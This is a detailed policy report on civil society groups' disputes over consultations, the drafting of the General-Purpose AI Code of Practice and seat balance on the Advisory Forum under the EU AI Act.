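# How EDRi, AlgorithmWatch and allied groups contest civil society's place in implementing the EU AI Act

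## The groups, the law and the ways in for outside voices

The Artificial Intelligence Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on AI. It entered into force in August 2024, and its duties take effect in stages. How it works in practice depends largely on documents that lawmakers left for later: guidelines from the European Commission (the EU's executive), a code of practice for companies that develop large AI models, and technical standards. Since 2024 a shifting alliance of civil society organisations (non-profit groups independent of government and business) has argued that companies have more say over these documents than groups acting in the public interest. European Digital Rights (EDRi), AlgorithmWatch and Access Now are the main groups making this argument.

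### The organisations

According to its *Annual Report 2025* (2026), EDRi is a network of 47 members, 12 affiliates and 9 observers, with a Brussels office of about 20 people that lobbies the EU institutions, runs joint campaigns and passes some grant money on to members. Its income in 2025 was about €2.47 million, of which 72% came from foundations and 17% from companies. Corporate funding is sensitive for groups that complain of corporate influence, and EDRi limits it. According to its *Funding* page, companies may supply at most 30% of the yearly budget, and no single corporate donation may exceed 7.5% of the previous year's income. The largest corporate donor in 2025, Vodafone Germany, gave €250,000. If that was a single donation, it complied with the second limit only if EDRi's 2024 income was more than €3.3 million.

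AlgorithmWatch is a Berlin non-profit founded in 2017. It explains to people how automated systems make decisions about them and advises those affected on legal remedies, according to its *From evidence to impact*. It does not belong to EDRi or any other organisation, according to its *Transparency & Governance reporting*, so EDRi's statements represent its position only if it signs them. The Alfred Landecker, Mercator and Schöpflin foundations and a German federal ministry each supplied more than a tenth of its 2025 budget. Grants made up €1.93 million of its roughly €2.01 million income that year, and it had 27 employees on average (AlgorithmWatch, *Financial statement as at 31.12.2025*, 2026).

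Access Now is much bigger than either. It is a Californian non-profit with a sister association in Brussels, and it works worldwide on internet shutdowns, spyware, data protection and AI. Its *Combined Financial Statements for the Years Ended December 31, 2024 and 2023* (2026) show that governments provided $8.3 million of its $16.8 million revenue in 2024. It also takes money from companies with a direct interest in the AI Act. The 2025 grant list on its *Funding* page includes $340,000 from Meta for a digital security helpline, $275,000 from Apple and $50,000 from Microsoft. Access Now responds in *Our funding, transparency, and a pathway to sustainability* that it insists on total independence from such funders in policy and advocacy, and that much of its private-sector money sponsors events such as its RightsCon conference.

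The allies that recur in this report include the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL), ARTICLE 19 and Amnesty International. ECNL, a foundation in The Hague, works on the freedoms of association, assembly and expression and on public participation in lawmaking, according to its *Annual report 2025* (2026). Its income is mostly grants, with some from consultancy. It is a member of EDRi and received an EDRi grant in 2025, and one of its legal advisers, Karolina Iwańska, sits on EDRi's board. ARTICLE 19, a British free-expression charity, is also a member. Institutional donors provided 57% of its 2023–24 funding, according to ARTICLE 19's *Our funding*, and the European Commission is on its donor list. Amnesty International is a human rights organisation funded mainly by individual donations. Its technology arm has observer status at EDRi, and its Security Lab examines devices for spyware.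 The lab found traces of spyware on a Serbian journalist's phone after police had held the device, according to the MacArthur Foundation's *Defending online rights and freedoms*.

The fourth, the European Consumer Organisation (BEUC), is not part of the network. It is an umbrella group for 42 consumer organisations in 31 countries (BEUC's *Memorandum for the Cyprus Presidency*, 2025). BEUC accepts no corporate funding, but about 40% of its €6.8 million income in 2024 came from the EU, mostly as an operating grant (BEUC's *Financial Information*). So none of these groups depends mainly on companies for funding, but several depend on governments, and BEUC and ARTICLE 19 take money from the institutions they criticise.

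During the three years of negotiation over the Act, EDRi coordinated a coalition on AI, and Access Now led a second one, Protect Not Surveil, on the use of AI against migrants. Insiders wrote the fullest account of what the groups gained. In *Towards an AI Act that serves people and society*, Iwańska, Skoric and colleagues (2024) credited civil society with the right of anyone to complain to a supervisory authority, the right to an explanation of certain decisions and the possibility of collective claims by consumers. They called the list of banned practices a major win. They also acknowledged losses, above all the wide exceptions for police and migration authorities. An earlier text would have obliged organisations that use high-risk AI to consult civil society and affected people when assessing its impact, but the final law includes this idea only in a recital, part of its non-binding explanatory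 preamble. That loss bears directly on the later disputes.

### The law and what it left open

The Act sorts uses of AI by risk. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists nine banned practices, including social scoring, the untargeted scraping of faces from the internet, and emotion recognition in workplaces and schools. Eight of the bans have applied since February 2025. The AI Omnibus, a 2026 law amending the Act, added the ninth, which covers systems that generate sexual images of people without their consent and takes effect in December 2026.

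High-risk systems, the tier below banned ones, include software that sorts job applications, marks exams or scores people for credit. Their providers must document them, manage their risks and register them in an EU database. Public bodies and some private ones that use these systems must also carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment. General-purpose AI models, the kind behind chatbots, have separate rules. Every provider must keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training content, with some relief for open-source models. Providers of the most capable models must also assess and reduce large-scale ("systemic") risks and report serious incidents. The general-purpose rules were originally due to apply in August 2025 and most of the high-risk rules in August 2026, but the AI Omnibus later moved the high-risk date.

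These duties are broad. The Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, for example, but leaves it to technical standards to specify what kind of oversight is needed and how much is enough. Two private bodies, CEN and CENELEC, write the standards. A company that follows a standard approved by the Commission is presumed to comply with the law, and an authority that thinks otherwise has to prove it. Iwańska and colleagues found that companies employed most of the experts on the responsible committee. Consumers, trade unions and environmental groups had one representative organisation each. For general-purpose models, a code of practice serves a similar purpose until a standard exists.

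Iwańska and colleagues used welfare risk scoring to explain who owes which duty, and the same example shows why the later detail matters to the people affected. Suppose a city buys software that sorts benefit applications and flags some for closer checks. If the software counts as high-risk, the city must assess its effect on fundamental rights and tell applicants that it uses AI, and someone who loses a benefit as a result can ask for an explanation. But Article 6 of the Act lets a supplier conclude that its own product poses no significant risk, for instance because it only performs a preparatory task for the official who decides. In that case neither the supplier nor the city has to meet the high-risk requirements. Systems that profile individuals cannot use this exemption. The applicant's protection therefore depends on whether flagging a file counts as preparatory work or as profiling,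 and a city or supplier would look for the answer in the Commission's guidelines on high-risk systems.

### Who decides and who advises

National authorities enforce most of the rules on AI systems and can investigate and impose fines. The Commission has most of the other powers. It issues the guidelines, accepts or rejects the standards, may approve codes of practice, and appoints the members of two of the advisory bodies.

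The Commission's AI Office, which sits inside its digital department, enforces the rules on general-purpose models. In mid-2024 the Commission expected the office to have around 140 staff. The plans mentioned legal experts, but Iwańska and colleagues noted that nothing required any of the staff to specialise in fundamental rights.

Three bodies advise:

- The AI Board consists of one representative per member state. It coordinates national enforcement and gives the Commission advice. The AI Office runs its secretariat and attends without a vote.
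- The Scientific Panel consists of independent experts whom the Commission selects. It supports the AI Office on general-purpose models and can send it a "qualified alert" when it suspects that a model poses systemic risk.
- The Advisory Forum consists of stakeholders, including companies, academics and civil society, and advises both the Board and the Commission.

Civil society can have access to this structure but has no vote anywhere in it. The legal basis for that access varies a good deal.

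### Three routes with different legal footing

Open consultations are the easiest way in, since anyone can answer one, but they carry the least legal weight. The Commission is free to set the answers aside. The Act requires outside input only in some cases; Iwańska and colleagues pointed to the design of the EU database and the guidelines on telling people when they are dealing with AI. They also advised groups to submit their own answers alongside any joint statement, because the Commission often publishes how many responses each type of organisation sent. These counts favour whichever side has more organisations with staff to spare.

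Article 56(3) allows the AI Office to invite model providers and national authorities "to participate in the drawing-up" of codes of practice. Civil society organisations, along with industry, academia and independent experts, "may support the process". This wording treats civil society no worse than business in general, but gives both a lesser role than the companies that the code is meant to bind. The word "may" creates no duty, so a group that the AI Office left out, or heard and ignored, could not claim a right under this paragraph. Civil society's role in practice therefore depended on how the AI Office chose to run the drafting of the first code in 2024 and 2025.

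Article 67 gives civil society a firmer footing, because it obliges the Commission to include it. According to the European Commission's *Article 67* page, an Advisory Forum "shall be established" with a balanced selection of stakeholders, "including industry, start-ups, SMEs, civil society and academia" (SMEs are small and medium-sized enterprises). The later dispute centres on a second rule, which requires the membership to be balanced between commercial and non-commercial interests and, on the commercial side, between SMEs and other firms.

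The Commission appoints the members, for an initial two years, from stakeholders with recognised expertise in AI. Five bodies are permanent members: the EU's Fundamental Rights Agency, its cybersecurity agency ENISA, and the standards organisations CEN, CENELEC and ETSI. The Forum elects two co-chairs, meets at least twice a year, can set up sub-groups and must publish an annual report.

The Advisory Forum's powers are modest. It may prepare opinions and recommendations "at the request of the Board or the Commission", but Article 67 gives it no express right to issue them uninvited and obliges nobody to reply. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Advisory Forum* (2026) explains that, under Articles 40 and 41, the Commission must consult the Forum before it requests new standards or drafts its own substitute for them. That is a real formal power, but the Commission had already asked the standards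 bodies to begin work on the AI Act in 2023, before the law existed, and it did not appoint the Forum until June 2026.

The balance rule is also loose, because Article 67 fixes no number of seats and does not define a non-commercial interest. A university or a public agency could fill the non-commercial side just as well as a rights group. Iwańska and colleagues saw this early and urged groups to press for a set number of civil society seats, equal to that of other stakeholders, and for a definition that would exclude organisations funded primarily by technology companies. They also wanted to exclude "longtermist" organisations, which focus on the far future and on AI as a threat to human existence, arguing that these distract policymakers from harms already happening. The balance rule supports the objection to company-funded groups but not the objection to longtermists, who may be just as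 non-commercial as EDRi. Article 67 requires expertise in AI, with no particular view of which risks matter most.

### What ECNL thought the groups would need

The August 2024 study was partly a guide to these routes and partly a request for money. ECNL wrote it for the European AI & Society Fund, a philanthropic pool with 17 funding partners that supported 60 organisations in 2025, according to the fund's *Annual report 2025*. EDRi received €128,434 from the fund that year. The study's conclusion that foundations should pay for more of this work therefore came from within the field that would receive the money, though that does not make it wrong.

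The skills they listed went well beyond campaigning. Groups would need lawyers to build test cases, researchers to find existing systems that ought to be banned or count as high-risk, and people able to say what a systemic risk is and which models pose one. Standards work required technical knowledge and time that few groups had, so Iwańska and colleagues expected only some organisations to take part. They suggested that the others send their input through the European trade union confederation, which coordinated the committee's work on fundamental rights. They also proposed a network of technologists whom funders could match with groups for defined tasks.

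The study recommended that funders pay separately for coordination, which includes organising meetings, sharing drafts and keeping joint positions consistent. It also asked them to support any organisation whose staff won a seat on the Forum or the Scientific Panel, and to offer emergency grants outside the usual cycles, since much of the work had begun without enough money. The study argued that philanthropy was the remaining option because public funding was limited and burdensome and corporate funding was a conflict of interest. It gave no figures in euros or staff, so it is hard to say how large the groups' shortfall was.

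In the study, Iwańska and colleagues used the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, as a precedent. They judged from a survey of organisations and four interviews that civil society had enjoyed good access to the Commission team enforcing that law. However, much of this access depended on personal contacts in Brussels, and many groups thought the Commission's more structured consultations were a poor use of their time. The researchers expected engagement on the AI Act to be harder, because the Commission and the groups sometimes had opposing aims on policing, national security and migration. They advised groups to press early for regular meetings between the Commission and civil society alone, and not to rely only on mixed bodies such as the Advisory Forum, where industry could easily outnumber them.

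## The AI Office's first consultations: banned uses and the Code of Practice

The bans were due to apply from 2 February 2025, and the Act requires the Commission to publish guidelines explaining them. To prepare the guidelines, the AI Office ran a consultation from 13 November to 11 December 2024. It also asked what counts as an "AI system", because none of the Act applies to software outside that definition.

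In January 2025, 23 organisations and four academics complained about how the office had run this consultation. The signatories included EDRi, AlgorithmWatch, Access Now, Amnesty International, ARTICLE 19 and ECNL. (The copy in AlgorithmWatch's *Upcoming Commission Guidelines on the AI Act Implementation* lists only 21 of the organisations.) According to EDRi's *Human rights and justice must be at the heart*, they objected to the lack of advance notice, the short deadline, the strict character limits and the lack of accessible formats. The Commission had not published draft guidelines, so they had to comment without seeing any. They also called some questions leading, citing Question 2, which asked for software that should fall outside the definition but not for software that should fall inside it.

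The form supports most of these complaints. Access Now's *Multi-Stakeholder Consultation for Commission Guidelines* (2024) shows that it came in English only and limited each written answer on the definition to 1,500 characters, or about 230 words. Question 2 reads as the groups described it. But the question before it asked which parts of the definition needed clarifying, which gave respondents room to argue for a wide definition. Access Now used that space to argue that a system's effects should count for more than its technique. The AI Office explained the missing draft in the form, saying that the Act had already settled the legal concepts and that it wanted practical examples to work from. A second round on a draft would still have been possible in principle, but the bans were due to apply less than eight weeks after the consultation closed.

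The groups first demanded that "simple" systems count as AI. They pointed to SyRI, a Dutch system for detecting welfare fraud that seemed simple and explainable but did great harm to the people it flagged. Access Now added that developers can convert a neural network into a set of rules that behaves the same way, so exempting rule-based software would let them avoid the law. But the Act's preamble excludes only systems whose rules people alone have defined, so the Act would arguably still cover a converted network. Access Now also wanted the Commission to presume that all algorithmic and predictive systems are covered. That would be difficult to grant through guidelines, which can only interpret the Act.

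The signatories also wanted the ban on social scoring to cover scores built on stand-ins for ethnicity or poverty, such as the postcodes used in the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, and on signs of "unusual living arrangements", which a Danish welfare system treated as a mark of risk. This reading would make some welfare software illegal, when it might otherwise only have to meet the high-risk requirements. They asked for police use of facial recognition to count as retrospective, and so escape the ban on live use, only after a delay of at least 24 hours.

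The Commission issued its guidelines in February 2025, weeks after the joint statement, so officials had little time to act on the statement's demands.

### How the experts drafted the Code

The AI Office gave outsiders much more time on the Code of Practice for general-purpose models. The European Commission's *The kick-off Plenary for the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) reports that the process began with a consultation in July 2024, which drew almost 430 submissions, and that nearly 1,000 people attended the online opening plenary on 30 September. Attendees came from model providers, companies that build on the models, universities and civil society, among others.

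The AI Office chose thirteen independent experts from applicants to write the text as chairs and vice-chairs of four working groups. One group dealt with transparency and copyright, and the other three dealt with how to assess systemic risk, how to reduce it by technical means, and how companies should govern it. The chairs of these three groups were Matthias Samwald, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the former member of the European Parliament Marietje Schaake.

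In each round the chairs published a draft, discussed it with the working groups online, took written comments and revised it. They also met the model providers separately. The first draft appeared on 14 November 2024 and the second on 19 December. According to the European Commission's *Second Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2024), written comments on the second draft were due by 15 January, so the comment period ran over Christmas, and two of the five working-group meetings on that draft took place after the deadline. The Commission had announced the third draft for the week of 17 February, but the chairs published it on 11 March and took comments until 30 March.

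Participants sent in 354 comment forms on the first draft, 379 on the second and 265 on the third. These totals come from a researcher's request for documents on AsktheEU, a public website for such requests. They include separate forms on risk assessment for the last two drafts, so some organisations may be counted twice. Even so, the third draft, which did most to weaken the protection of fundamental rights, drew the fewest forms.

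### Who could talk to the drafters

In April 2025 two groups that campaign against corporate lobbying, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, published an investigation of the drafting. They interviewed participants, some anonymously, and obtained confidential papers that Google and Microsoft had sent to member states. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access* does not give the number of interviews, and most of the participants it quotes were unhappy with the process. The lobby papers are better evidence than the interviews because they record what the companies asked for in their own words.

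The main finding was that model providers had workshops with the chairs that nobody else could attend. Fifteen US companies, including Google, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and OpenAI, made up nearly half of those invited. About 350 other organisations had to rely on the working groups and plenaries. Participants submitted questions for these meetings in advance through Slido, an online polling tool, and voted for the ones they liked. The AI Office normally took the ten most popular, though sources said it sometimes avoided controversial ones. Dinah van der Geest of ARTICLE 19 said there was no chat and that participants could respond to speakers only with emojis.

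The European Commission said participants could comment at these meetings and had two more weeks to do so in writing. Some participants did speak after applying for a slot, but the deadline for applying sometimes passed before they had seen the document under discussion. Nicole Pfister Fetz of the European Writers' Council asked for a full list of participants and did not get one, so she wrote down names from the screen and looked them up afterwards to find possible allies.

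The AI Office had never hidden the provider workshops. It announced the first one in October 2024, explaining that the companies should be able to discuss the Code directly with the chairs because it was mainly addressed to them. In the European Commission's *First workshop for general-purpose AI model providers* (2024), the office also promised to share summary minutes with all plenary participants. Corporate Europe Observatory's sources said they never received the minutes. Some minutes seem to exist, since the researcher who requested documents in December 2025 listed those of five workshops among the papers the Commission held. The Commission sent files in several batches in 2026.

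Civil society groups had long asked for their own workshop but got one only after the third draft. Van der Geest said officials told them there that only minor changes were still possible. This is probably the most damaging detail in the investigation. Separate meetings for companies are easy to defend because the Code binds them, but that does not explain why everyone else had to wait until the text was nearly finished.

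Jimmy Farrell of the think tank Pour Demain was less critical, calling the arrangement a possible compromise in which the AI Office included civil society, though the Act did not require it, and gave providers direct access in return. In a private meeting with the Commission in January 2025, Google complained that other stakeholders "heavily outweighed" model developers. Google was right at least about the numbers. If 15 companies were nearly half of the providers, there were a little over 30 providers, fewer than one in ten of the organisations involved.

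By contrast, *Democracy and Electoral Processes*, from the European Partnership for Democracy, which supports democracy work in Europe and abroad, puts civil society at only 11% of participants and industry at nearly half. It cites no source for either share and does not make clear whether they refer to people or organisations. The Commission's announcements of the drafts give only overall totals, so they do not settle the matter. These shares are still compatible with Google's complaint, because "industry" also includes trade associations and the many companies that use AI models without developing them. Such companies do not always want what Google wants, since a firm that builds a product on someone else's model may prefer strict duties for the model's developer.

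Staff numbers probably mattered more than seats. Many civil society groups had one or two people following the whole process, and a source at a non-profit said the big technology companies' policy teams outnumbered all of civil society's. Short deadlines therefore hurt these groups more than the companies, even when they applied to everyone.

The Commission did not answer the investigators before publication. Afterwards, its spokesperson Thomas Regnier denied any "structural favouring" and said that all participants had the same opportunity to engage "through the same channels" (Kroet, *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice*). The claim about equal channels is hard to reconcile with the Commission's announcement that it would offer providers workshops in addition to the meetings open to everyone.

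### The consultants

The investigators also looked at the consultancies Wavestone and Intellera and the Brussels think tank CEPS, which helped the AI Office run the process as contractors. Wavestone had a contract to help French companies adopt Microsoft's Copilot and won a Microsoft partner award in late 2024, while it was working on the Code. Intellera belonged to Accenture, which describes itself as a key partner of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. CEPS had Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft among its corporate members, which pay €15,000 to €30,000 a year.

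Insiders said that the contractors organised meetings, collected questions and reviewed or summarised written comments. The summaries are the sensitive part, because a busy chair might read one instead of several hundred submissions. The investigators gave no example of a slanted summary. Christoph Demmke, a professor of public management whom they consulted, said that such ties are not automatically a conflict of interest. He thought the arrangement was legal but possibly problematic from a democratic point of view, and wanted to know whether the contractors had declared their ties and whether the Commission had checked them. Wavestone declined to discuss its tasks, and the other two contractors did not reply.

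In mid-2025 Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration in the EU institutions. Kroet's *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code* reports their argument that the Commission should have rejected contractors with a commercial interest in the rules. The Ombudsman had warned the Commission about a similar contract in a 2020 case. No decision on the new complaint appears to have been made public by December 2026.

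A different complaint by Corporate Europe Observatory, about the technical standards for the AI Act, got further. The European Commission had to answer an Ombudsman inquiry about how it keeps the adoption of those standards transparent and accountable. On 27 November 2026 the Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission to make the development of the standards more transparent (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

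### How fundamental rights became optional

The most serious dispute over the Code's content was about which risks providers of the most capable models must look for. The second draft listed risks that providers had to assess, including nuclear risks, loss of human oversight and large-scale illegal discrimination. A separate list of "additional risks for consideration" included most risks to fundamental rights, democracy and the environment.

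Google and Microsoft, two of the largest providers, asked in identical wording for discrimination to be moved to the optional list, and the chairs moved it in the third draft. Corporate Europe Observatory treats this as proof that the two companies coordinated and that their lobbying worked. The identical wording points to a shared text, perhaps from a trade association. The evidence that lobbying caused the change is weaker, because the chairs gave their own reasons and the investigators had no record of the chairs' deliberations.

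The third draft also weakened the copyright requirements. Earlier drafts would have made providers check the copyright status of datasets they obtained from others, and Google and Microsoft objected. The third draft required providers only to "make reasonable efforts to obtain adequate information".

A week after the third draft appeared, the Centre for Democracy and Technology (CDT) criticised it in *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025). CDT pointed out that the Act's definition of systemic risk expressly mentions fundamental rights and that the preamble gives discrimination and harm to privacy as examples. Members of the European Parliament who had negotiated the Act then wrote to Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for technology, that they had never meant assessment of these risks to be voluntary. Agence Europe counted seven of them in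 *Latest version of General Purpose AI Code of Practice*, while Corporate Europe Observatory counted eight current and former members.

In late March, 16 organisations and individuals sent Virkkunen their own letter, which CDT published as *Civil society's urgent warning*. The signatories included ARTICLE 19, ECNL, CDT's European office, the Ada Lovelace Institute, Pour Demain and the children's rights group 5Rights. Although ARTICLE 19 and ECNL are EDRi members, EDRi itself did not sign, and neither did AlgorithmWatch or Access Now, so the letter cannot be taken as their position on the Code.

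The signatories warned that an optional list would weaken other parts of the Code too. Outside evaluators would examine only the risks that a provider had selected. A European company building on a model could ask for information about discrimination, and the provider could refuse because it had never put discrimination on its list. The signatories also answered three arguments for the third draft:

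- **Compliance would be easier if the Code followed safety frameworks that companies already had.** The signatories replied that all but one of those frameworks failed to address human rights and child sexual abuse material in any meaningful way. Meta's and Google's left out bias and discrimination.
- **Harm to rights arises mainly in finished products, so the companies that build them should assess it.** The signatories replied that the way a developer trains and adjusts a model also affects these risks, and that the Act gives model providers their own duty whatever others have to do.
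- **A systemic risk must come from a model's "high-impact capabilities".** The signatories called this a misreading and cited the negotiators' letter.

The last argument is the hardest to settle. Small, weak models can also discriminate, so discrimination does not obviously stem from the capabilities that distinguish the most advanced models. But the Act includes harm to fundamental rights in its definition of systemic risk, and a reading that excludes almost all such harm would make those words pointless. The negotiators' letter is good evidence of what some of them intended, but it does not bind a court.

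### Staying or walking out

Because the Code was voluntary, companies could threaten not to sign. Meta called the second draft "regulatory overreach", and its chief lobbyist said the company would not sign without significant changes. Google also cast doubt on its participation. A civil society representative told Corporate Europe Observatory that without the companies' signatures the Code would be "a joke". The signatories of the March letter feared that the chairs were under huge pressure to pare down the text in order to win more signatures.

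Civil society groups could threaten only to leave, which was a much weaker threat. Reporters Without Borders, which had raised concerns about deepfakes, propaganda and inaccurate information from language models, did leave, according to Corporate Europe Observatory. Others stayed because they feared that the minimum requirements would drop further without them. One representative acknowledged that by staying, the groups helped the Commission present the result as the work of everyone involved. In *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025), the European Commission later said that more than 1,000 stakeholders, including civil society, had contributed to the Code.

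The Commission missed the Act's 2 May 2025 deadline for finishing the Code. In the last weeks, it gave a few leading US companies privileged access, according to *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* (Nemitz and Oueslati, 2025). The US government had also written to the Commission in April to object to the Code.

### What the final Code requires

The final Code, which the Commission published on 10 July 2025, is stronger on fundamental rights than the third draft. *Safety and Security Chapter* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) includes "a high level of protection of health, safety, and fundamental rights" among its objectives. Providers who sign must now search for five types of risk: to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. They use these types to compile a list of risks before major decisions such as releasing a model (ALLAI,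 *GPAI COP Policy Analysis*, 2025).

A shorter list names the risks that a provider must assess in every case. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, there are four:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats
- loss of control over the model
- help with cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation

Discrimination did not return to the mandatory list. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) describes the outcome as a compromise and notes that the four risks barely touch on fundamental rights, except to a limited extent under manipulation.

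Suppose a powerful model, used by thousands of employers, systematically rates applicants with foreign names lower. Under the second draft, its provider would have had to test for this as large-scale illegal discrimination. Under the third draft, the provider would have had to test for it only if the risk was reasonably foreseeable and specific to the model's high-impact capabilities. Van der Geest complained that providers would decide for themselves what was foreseeable. Under the final Code, the provider must consider risks to fundamental rights when it lists systemic risks, but it can still conclude that this one is not systemic and leave it out. The AI Office can question that conclusion more easily than it could have questioned the omission of an optional risk.

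The groups that stayed could therefore point to a real improvement after March. How much they contributed to it is unclear, since the Act's negotiators, who had more authority, had pressed for the same thing. EPD welcomed the explicit mention of democratic processes and manipulation but found the wording too vague to protect elections.

Andrews, in *European Commission receives final version of General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, writes that providers that sign the Code can expect a lighter administrative burden and more legal certainty. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) reports that 24 had signed by early 2026, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Meta still refused. Meta can opt out of the Code without consequence, as EPD complained, but it must still meet the same legal duties under the Act and show by other means that it does.

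## The Advisory Forum: a late start and a dispute over balance

The law requires civil society to have a place in the Advisory Forum, unlike in the drafting of the Code of Practice. The Commission took applications from 17 July to 14 September 2025, according to MLex's *EU seeks AI experts for an advisory forum* (2025). It then appointed nobody for eight and a half months.

### The April 2026 letter

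On 29 April 2026, 30 organisations and five individuals wrote to Lucilla Sioli, the head of the AI Office, to complain about the delay. ECNL coordinated the letter, according to Statewatch's *Joint letter to challenge the delay and limited transparency*. The signatories included EDRi, AlgorithmWatch, Access Now, Amnesty International, ARTICLE 19 and BEUC, along with groups from outside digital policy, such as the European Disability Forum, the European Network Against Racism and a federation of public service unions.

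EDRi's *The EU AI Office must prioritise setting up the Advisory Forum* (2026) demands that the AI Office prioritise setting up the Forum, clarify the timeline and process, and take concrete measures so that civil society can help implement and enforce the Act outside the Forum too. The signatories said they had already asked about the timeline several times without getting a sufficient answer.

Their main argument, in the text that ECNL (2026) published, was that the delay most hurt groups with little access to the EU institutions, even though companies were waiting for seats too. Without the Forum, the AI Office and the AI Board discussed the bans, the high-risk categories and the fundamental rights duties mostly between themselves. Outsiders needed contacts, knowledge of the institutions and a base near Brussels to influence those discussions, and many groups that work with the people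 most exposed to AI's risks have none of these.

The signatories gave no example of a decision that had gone wrong for this reason. The AI Board's calendar supports part of their case. The Board met eight times before the Forum's first meeting, according to the European Commission, and three of those meetings fell between the application deadline and the appointments. Iwańska and colleagues found that personal contacts had also mattered under the Digital Services Act. But the argument is weaker for the best-known signatories. EDRi, BEUC and Access Now all have a base in Brussels, so they were speaking mainly for smaller groups.

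The signatories also argued that a shared forum lets groups of any size hear what the other side tells the Commission, which they called a "key transparency measure". During the drafting of the Code, by contrast, Corporate Europe Observatory had to obtain confidential papers to learn what Google and Microsoft were asking for.

The signatories also said that their funding was uncertain and that they needed predictable dates to raise money and keep staff free. An organisation that applied in September 2025 could not know for months whether it would need someone to fill a seat.

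They called the Forum the only formal mechanism for gathering advice from different kinds of stakeholders, which is a slight overstatement. It is the only standing body of this kind, but the Act also requires a few consultations.

### Appointment without an explanation

The Commission appointed the Forum and the 60 members of the Scientific Panel on 1 June 2026. It chose 174 Forum members from more than 700 applications. The five permanent members, which FRA (2026) lists separately, bring the total to 179. The Forum held its first meeting online on 19 June.

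The European Commission's announcement, *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026), gives no reason for the delay. It describes a selection aimed at a balance of gender and geography and a mix of expertise, covering AI literacy, general-purpose AI and the sectors under the Act. Sorting 700 applications by so many criteria takes time, but probably not eight months. The Commission did not break a legal deadline, because Article 67 sets none.

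That spring the Commission assembled another expert group much faster. Agence Europe's *European Commission wants to bring together experts in "frontier AI"* (2026) reported on 5 March that applications had opened for a forum of European AI developers, investors, industrial companies and researchers. According to the European Commission's *Calling experts! European Expert Forum on Frontier AI* (2026), its first meeting was set for 23 April, seven weeks later. The comparison is loose because the AI Act does not govern that forum, so no balance rule in the Act constrained the choice of experts. Still, it suggests that the Commission could move quickly on a body made up mostly of developers and investors while the Advisory Forum, which had to include civil society, was waiting.

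The appointments came 33 days after the letter. The Commission must have assessed most of the applications before the letter was sent, so the letter at most sped up the last steps.

ECNL later complained that the delay had kept organised stakeholder advice out of the guidelines on high-risk systems, the guidelines on banned practices and the AI Omnibus. But the Commission had issued its first guidelines on banned practices in February 2025, five months before it invited applications to the Forum, so the late appointments could have affected only later work on that guidance.

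### Is 36 out of 174 a fair share?

The dispute over balance started a month after the appointments, when ECNL published *Four things to know about the EU AI Act Advisory Forum* (2026). ECNL counted 36 of the 174 members (21%) as coming from organisations registered as non-profits. It concluded that only a fifth of the seats had gone to "groups focused on advancing rights and public interest", although the Act requires balance.

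That conclusion infers an organisation's purpose from its legal form. Trade associations are often non-profits, so some of the 36 may represent companies. Universities and public agencies are not commercial but may well be missing from a count of registered non-profits. ECNL did not name the 36. The European Commission gives no breakdown by type on its page about the Forum and refers readers to the Register of Commission Expert Groups for the members.

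Whether 36 is too few also depends on which groups the Commission has to balance. Article 67 has one rule on the mix of stakeholders and another on commercial and non-commercial interests. Neither requires equal numbers, but equal shares are a convenient yardstick.

| What the Commission must balance | Equal share of 174 seats | Position of the 36 non-profits |
|---|---|---|
| Commercial and non-commercial interests | 87 for each side | Equal if 51 other members are non-commercial |
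| The four groups in ECNL's explainer: civil society, academia, start-ups and industry | 43 or 44 for each group | Seven or eight seats short |
| The five groups in Article 67, which adds SMEs | About 35 for each group | One seat more than an equal share |

The five-way split suits the Commission best, but it cannot be the only test of balance. Industry, start-ups and SMEs are all commercial, so equal shares would give business three fifths of the Forum and conflict with the rule on balancing commercial and non-commercial interests. Whether the Forum meets that rule depends on how many of the other 138 members are non-commercial.

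Whether non-commercial members make up half the forum depends largely on academics. *Nicola Gatti appointed to the AI Act Advisory Forum* (Politecnico di Milano, 2026) announced the appointment of a professor, who would normally count as non-commercial. If academia had as many seats as the non-profits, the two groups would together hold 72 seats, or 41%. They would then need 15 more members from organisations such as trade unions and public agencies to reach half.

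ECNL could fairly reply that academics can't replace rights groups. A professor of machine learning may know little about welfare or policing, and some university research depends on company money. The fixed quota and funding test that Iwańska and colleagues proposed in 2024 would have solved part of this problem, but Article 67 includes neither.

Other members are harder to place:

- **Research centres.** TECNALIA (2026), a Spanish applied research centre, has a seat on the Forum and another on the Scientific Panel. Such centres often work for companies as well as on publicly funded projects, so they could fall on either side.
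- **Employers' federations.** The Act's preamble, in the text given by Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 150*, includes "the social partners" in civil society. That term covers employers' organisations as well as trade unions. A business federation could therefore count as civil society in the mix of stakeholders and as commercial in the balance of interests.
- **Individual experts.** Some members clearly represent an organisation, but Politecnico di Milano announced the appointment of Gatti himself. A person who sits in a personal capacity has no legal form to count, and someone would have to judge that person's interests separately.

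Companies are easier to classify, even when they say they serve the public good. EcoVadis (2026), which sells services for sustainable supply chains, presented its seat as part of a commitment to responsible AI, but it still has a commercial interest.

ECNL's count therefore shows that rights groups are a small minority, probably a fifth of the members or fewer. This is not enough to establish that the Commission broke Article 67, because the non-commercial share could be anywhere from well under a third to about half, depending on how academics and public bodies are counted. ECNL has a stronger case that people who bear the risks of AI have too few advocates among the members.

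### Who has a seat

At least two signatories of the April letter are on the Forum. Karolina Iwańska, who co-wrote the 2024 study, represents ECNL, and Laura Lázaro Cabrera represents CDT's European office (CDT Europe). EDRi, AlgorithmWatch and Access Now do not appear to have announced seats of their own, though they may have them. EDRi has at least an indirect link through Iwańska, who is on its board.

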